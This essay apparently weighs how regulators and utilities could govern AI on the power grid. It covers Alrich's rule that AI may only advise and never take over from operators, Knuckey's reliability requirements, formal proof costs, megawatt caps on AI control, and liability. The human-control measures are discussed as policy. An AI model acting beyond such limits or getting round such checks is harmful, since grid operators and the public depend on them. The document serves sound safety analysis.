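Tom Alrich, a consultant who writes about the CIP cybersecurity standards, argues in Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* that an AI agent should never control the grid. People accept a risky technology if they can assess the risk beforehand and its supplier can fix serious faults or warn people about them. Alrich thinks language models meet neither condition. Nobody can predict what a model will do by reading it, and a supplier that blocks one bad action doesn't know whether it will return in a slightly different form.

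Energy Central's *AI and Critical Infrastructure* reduces Alrich's position to four rules. The AI may only advise. It may not take over if the person hasn't decided within a set time. It may not object if the person does nothing. Company policy may not force the person to accept the AI's advice. These rules need no new science, and an auditor could check most of them in an afternoon.

The obvious objection is that people can't always act fast enough. The final collapse in Spain and Portugal took 24 seconds, too little time for anyone to weigh advice. Alrich would leave the fastest decisions to conventional relays and controllers, which is a good answer where they can do the job. It's a reason to keep the conventional relay on the utility's transmission line, for example, but it is less convincing for the Oxford project, because no person could approve separate commands to a million heat pumps.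 Grid operators would have to manage without the heat pumps' help or use simpler rules, such as pausing a device when frequency drops.

Alrich also writes that the grid "needs 100% certainty", a standard that nothing on the grid meets. Relays and operators sometimes fail, which is why engineers install backups. The four rules cover every kind of AI, but the argument that nobody can audit a language model doesn't apply to a small neural network that a solver can check.

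The rules' biggest weakness is that they don't cover an AI that only advises. Alrich points out this gap in the CIP standards but sees little risk in it unless staff follow the AI blindly. Yet experts who aren't naive can still follow bad advice, like the pathologists who gave up correct answers after seeing an AI's estimate, and bad advice from the switching assistant could endanger a crew.

### Should requirements depend on the use?

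In *AI Has to be Reliable Before We Trust it with our Grid*, Knuckey (2026) argues that regulators who treat AI as a single technology risk regulating the wrong thing. Language models vary their answers by design, which may help someone write a conference speech but could kill someone during a switching operation. Knuckey wants AI for such work to always give the same answer under the same conditions, draw on structured knowledge of the equipment, indicate when it can't answer, and let operators trace its reasoning to the source documents.

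Knuckey describes a demonstration in which an operator told an AI to open a disconnector in a simulated substation. The AI refused because a circuit breaker had to open first. The software had extracted that rule from the utility's operating procedure, so no programmer had to write it. Turning written safeguards into automatic checks this way could save a great deal of work, but if the software missed an exception in the procedure, it would enforce the mistake every time. An engineer would still have to compare the extracted rules with the procedure and try some forbidden commands.

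Knuckey's requirements came from conversations with companies that sell these systems, and none of the requirements includes a number. A system can also be consistent without being safe. A neural network whose learned numbers are fixed will normally give the same answer to the same input, even when that answer is wrong, and an attacker could exploit this.

Others in the industry agree with the general principle that riskier uses of AI need closer scrutiny. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) helps utilities match the rigor of their review to the consequences of failure. In *Integrating AI into Compliance Programs*, Schlottmann expects stronger evidence for AI that could influence decisions about reliability or security than for AI that organizes information.

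Mark Bailey of the National Intelligence University proposes a broader category in HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*. He wants regulators to treat AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk, with standards, reporting and the kind of scrutiny that nuclear plants and aircraft get. Taken literally, his proposal would put the load-forecasting tool in the same category as the relay.

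Any system of categories leads to disputes about where a product belongs, as the EU's trouble with the term "safety component" shows. Vendors have a strong incentive to describe their products as advisory. Regulators could make that label harder to misuse by asking what the AI's output can physically reach, because a technician can test whether a command from the AI opens a breaker.

### Are flexible principles enough?

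Ofgem, the British energy regulator, is the clearest example of the flexible approach. According to *AI will transform the energy industry in time*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, Ofgem considered existing law sufficient when it drafted its AI guidance, wanted to keep the regulatory burden low, and planned to keep its position under review. The best argument for this approach is that detailed rules arrive late, delay useful tools, and go out of date. The EU, for example, has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI. *AI for the Grid*, from the US think tank CSIS, similarly urges policymakers to prioritize immediately useful grid applications while moderating the risks.

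The people who wrote a weak safety case may be the only ones likely to notice its weakness before an accident. Ofgem can act when a company breaches its license, but by then the AI may have been running for years. One complaint, in a post on Energy Central, is that North American utilities install a tool, collect evidence and find out 18 months later whether they will be fined. New York's regulator has only just begun asking utilities what AI they use, and Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* that the regulator worries about their growing reliance on AI for everyday work.

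A regulator could keep flexible principles and still close much of this gap by requiring utilities to file a safety case before connecting any AI in closed loop, and by hiring outside engineers to examine a sample. An opinion piece in Utility Dive suggests questions a reviewer might ask, such as whether the company can produce a full record of any decision the AI made in the past three years. This would cost far less than a proof for every system, though a reviewer who only read the documents could miss a safeguard that didn't work.

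Pinsent Masons expect regulators to scrutinize AI more closely as it becomes more central to energy systems, as they did with cybersecurity. That may be sensible, provided they do so before the first serious accident.

Proof seems unlikely to become compulsory soon. The EU's AI Act doesn't require it, the White House wants faster nuclear licensing, and Ammann thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than it was in 2024. For the next few years, a utility that wants a proof will probably have to ask for it in a contract.

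### What would each choice cost?

Proof has been expensive. The proof of the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years, which would cost £3 million at an assumed £150,000 per person-year. That is too much to spend on one battery, but it comes to £3,000 per controller if a vendor sells 1,000 identical ones. Requiring proof would be much cheaper if utilities could reuse a vendor's proof and check only the assumptions that depend on their own site.

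Proof should also become easier. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* reports that AI's success rate on one set of formal mathematics problems rose from 26% to 63% in a year, and AI has improved much since then. The main historical obstacle is that the effort of proof rises steeply with the size of the system, and Ammann hopes that AI will overcome this. But people would still have to check the specification and the assumptions, and Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on both.

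A small utility with a single protection engineer might struggle to judge whether a vendor's assumptions fit its network, but under flexible principles the same engineer would have to design the whole safety argument. There are few figures on what this work costs small utilities. If AI doubles the time spent on safety assurance, as the robotic glovebox team expected, a large company could absorb the extra work more easily than a small one. Several small utilities could share an independent assessor, or buy a barrier that a laboratory has already tested.

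Keeping AI out has drawbacks too. Dalrymple puts Britain's spending on balancing the grid at more than £3 billion a year, so an AI that cut it by 1% would save about £30 million annually. The Oxford researchers cite an International Energy Agency estimate that smart flexibility could cut the cost of reinforcing the world's networks by $270 billion by 2040, but this covers all flexible demand, not just the part that needs AI. Dalrymple also points to outages that AI might help prevent. The blackout in Spain and Portugal caused at least eight deaths and billions of euros in damage, and a substation fire near Heathrow Airport in 2025 led to more than 1,300 canceled flights.

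A strict rule for closed-loop control would still allow some of these benefits. To help prevent a fire like Heathrow's, an AI would mainly need to spot overheating or degraded oil in a transformer and warn someone. In Spain, where operators had to connect voltage-lowering equipment by hand, conventional automation might also have helped.

Weighing regular savings against a rare disaster is harder. Suppose an AI saves £30 million a year, and a major blackout would cost £3 billion. The savings disappear if the AI adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of such a blackout. Ruling out an increase that large with 95% confidence would take 300 years of operation without an AI-caused blackout, by the 3/n rule for failure-free trials. The utility could avoid much of this problem, without proof about the neural network, by limiting how many megawatts any one AI controls so that its worst mistake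 stays within the grid's reserves. It would still need evidence that the limit works.

### Who pays when an untested safeguard fails?

Suppose a utility's procedure requires an operator to take manual control within ten minutes if the AI fails. Nobody has practiced it, and when the AI does fail, the operator takes 40 minutes. In North America, regulators would look first to the utility. According to the Energy Central post, Duke Energy paid $10 million for violations of the CIP standards after NERC found weak management oversight, missing internal controls and deficient processes. The post warns that "the AI recommended it" would be no defense. Those violations concerned cybersecurity, so they are only a rough guide to how a regulator would treat a failed AI safeguard. The written procedure could even count against the utility, because it would show that managers knew about the danger.

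A $10 million penalty is tiny compared with a blackout that costs billions. Customers bear much of that loss, in spoiled food, closed businesses and sometimes deaths. So a utility that skips an expensive test keeps the savings but pays for only part of the damage if the safeguard fails. This is a strong reason for regulators to demand evidence before connection, whether a proof, a test or a timed drill.

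The vendor's contract with the utility will largely determine how much the vendor pays. Before relying on a vendor's proof, the utility should ask the vendor to accept liability for false statements about what the proof covers and for any update the vendor installs without notice. If the vendor refuses, the utility should budget for its own tests.
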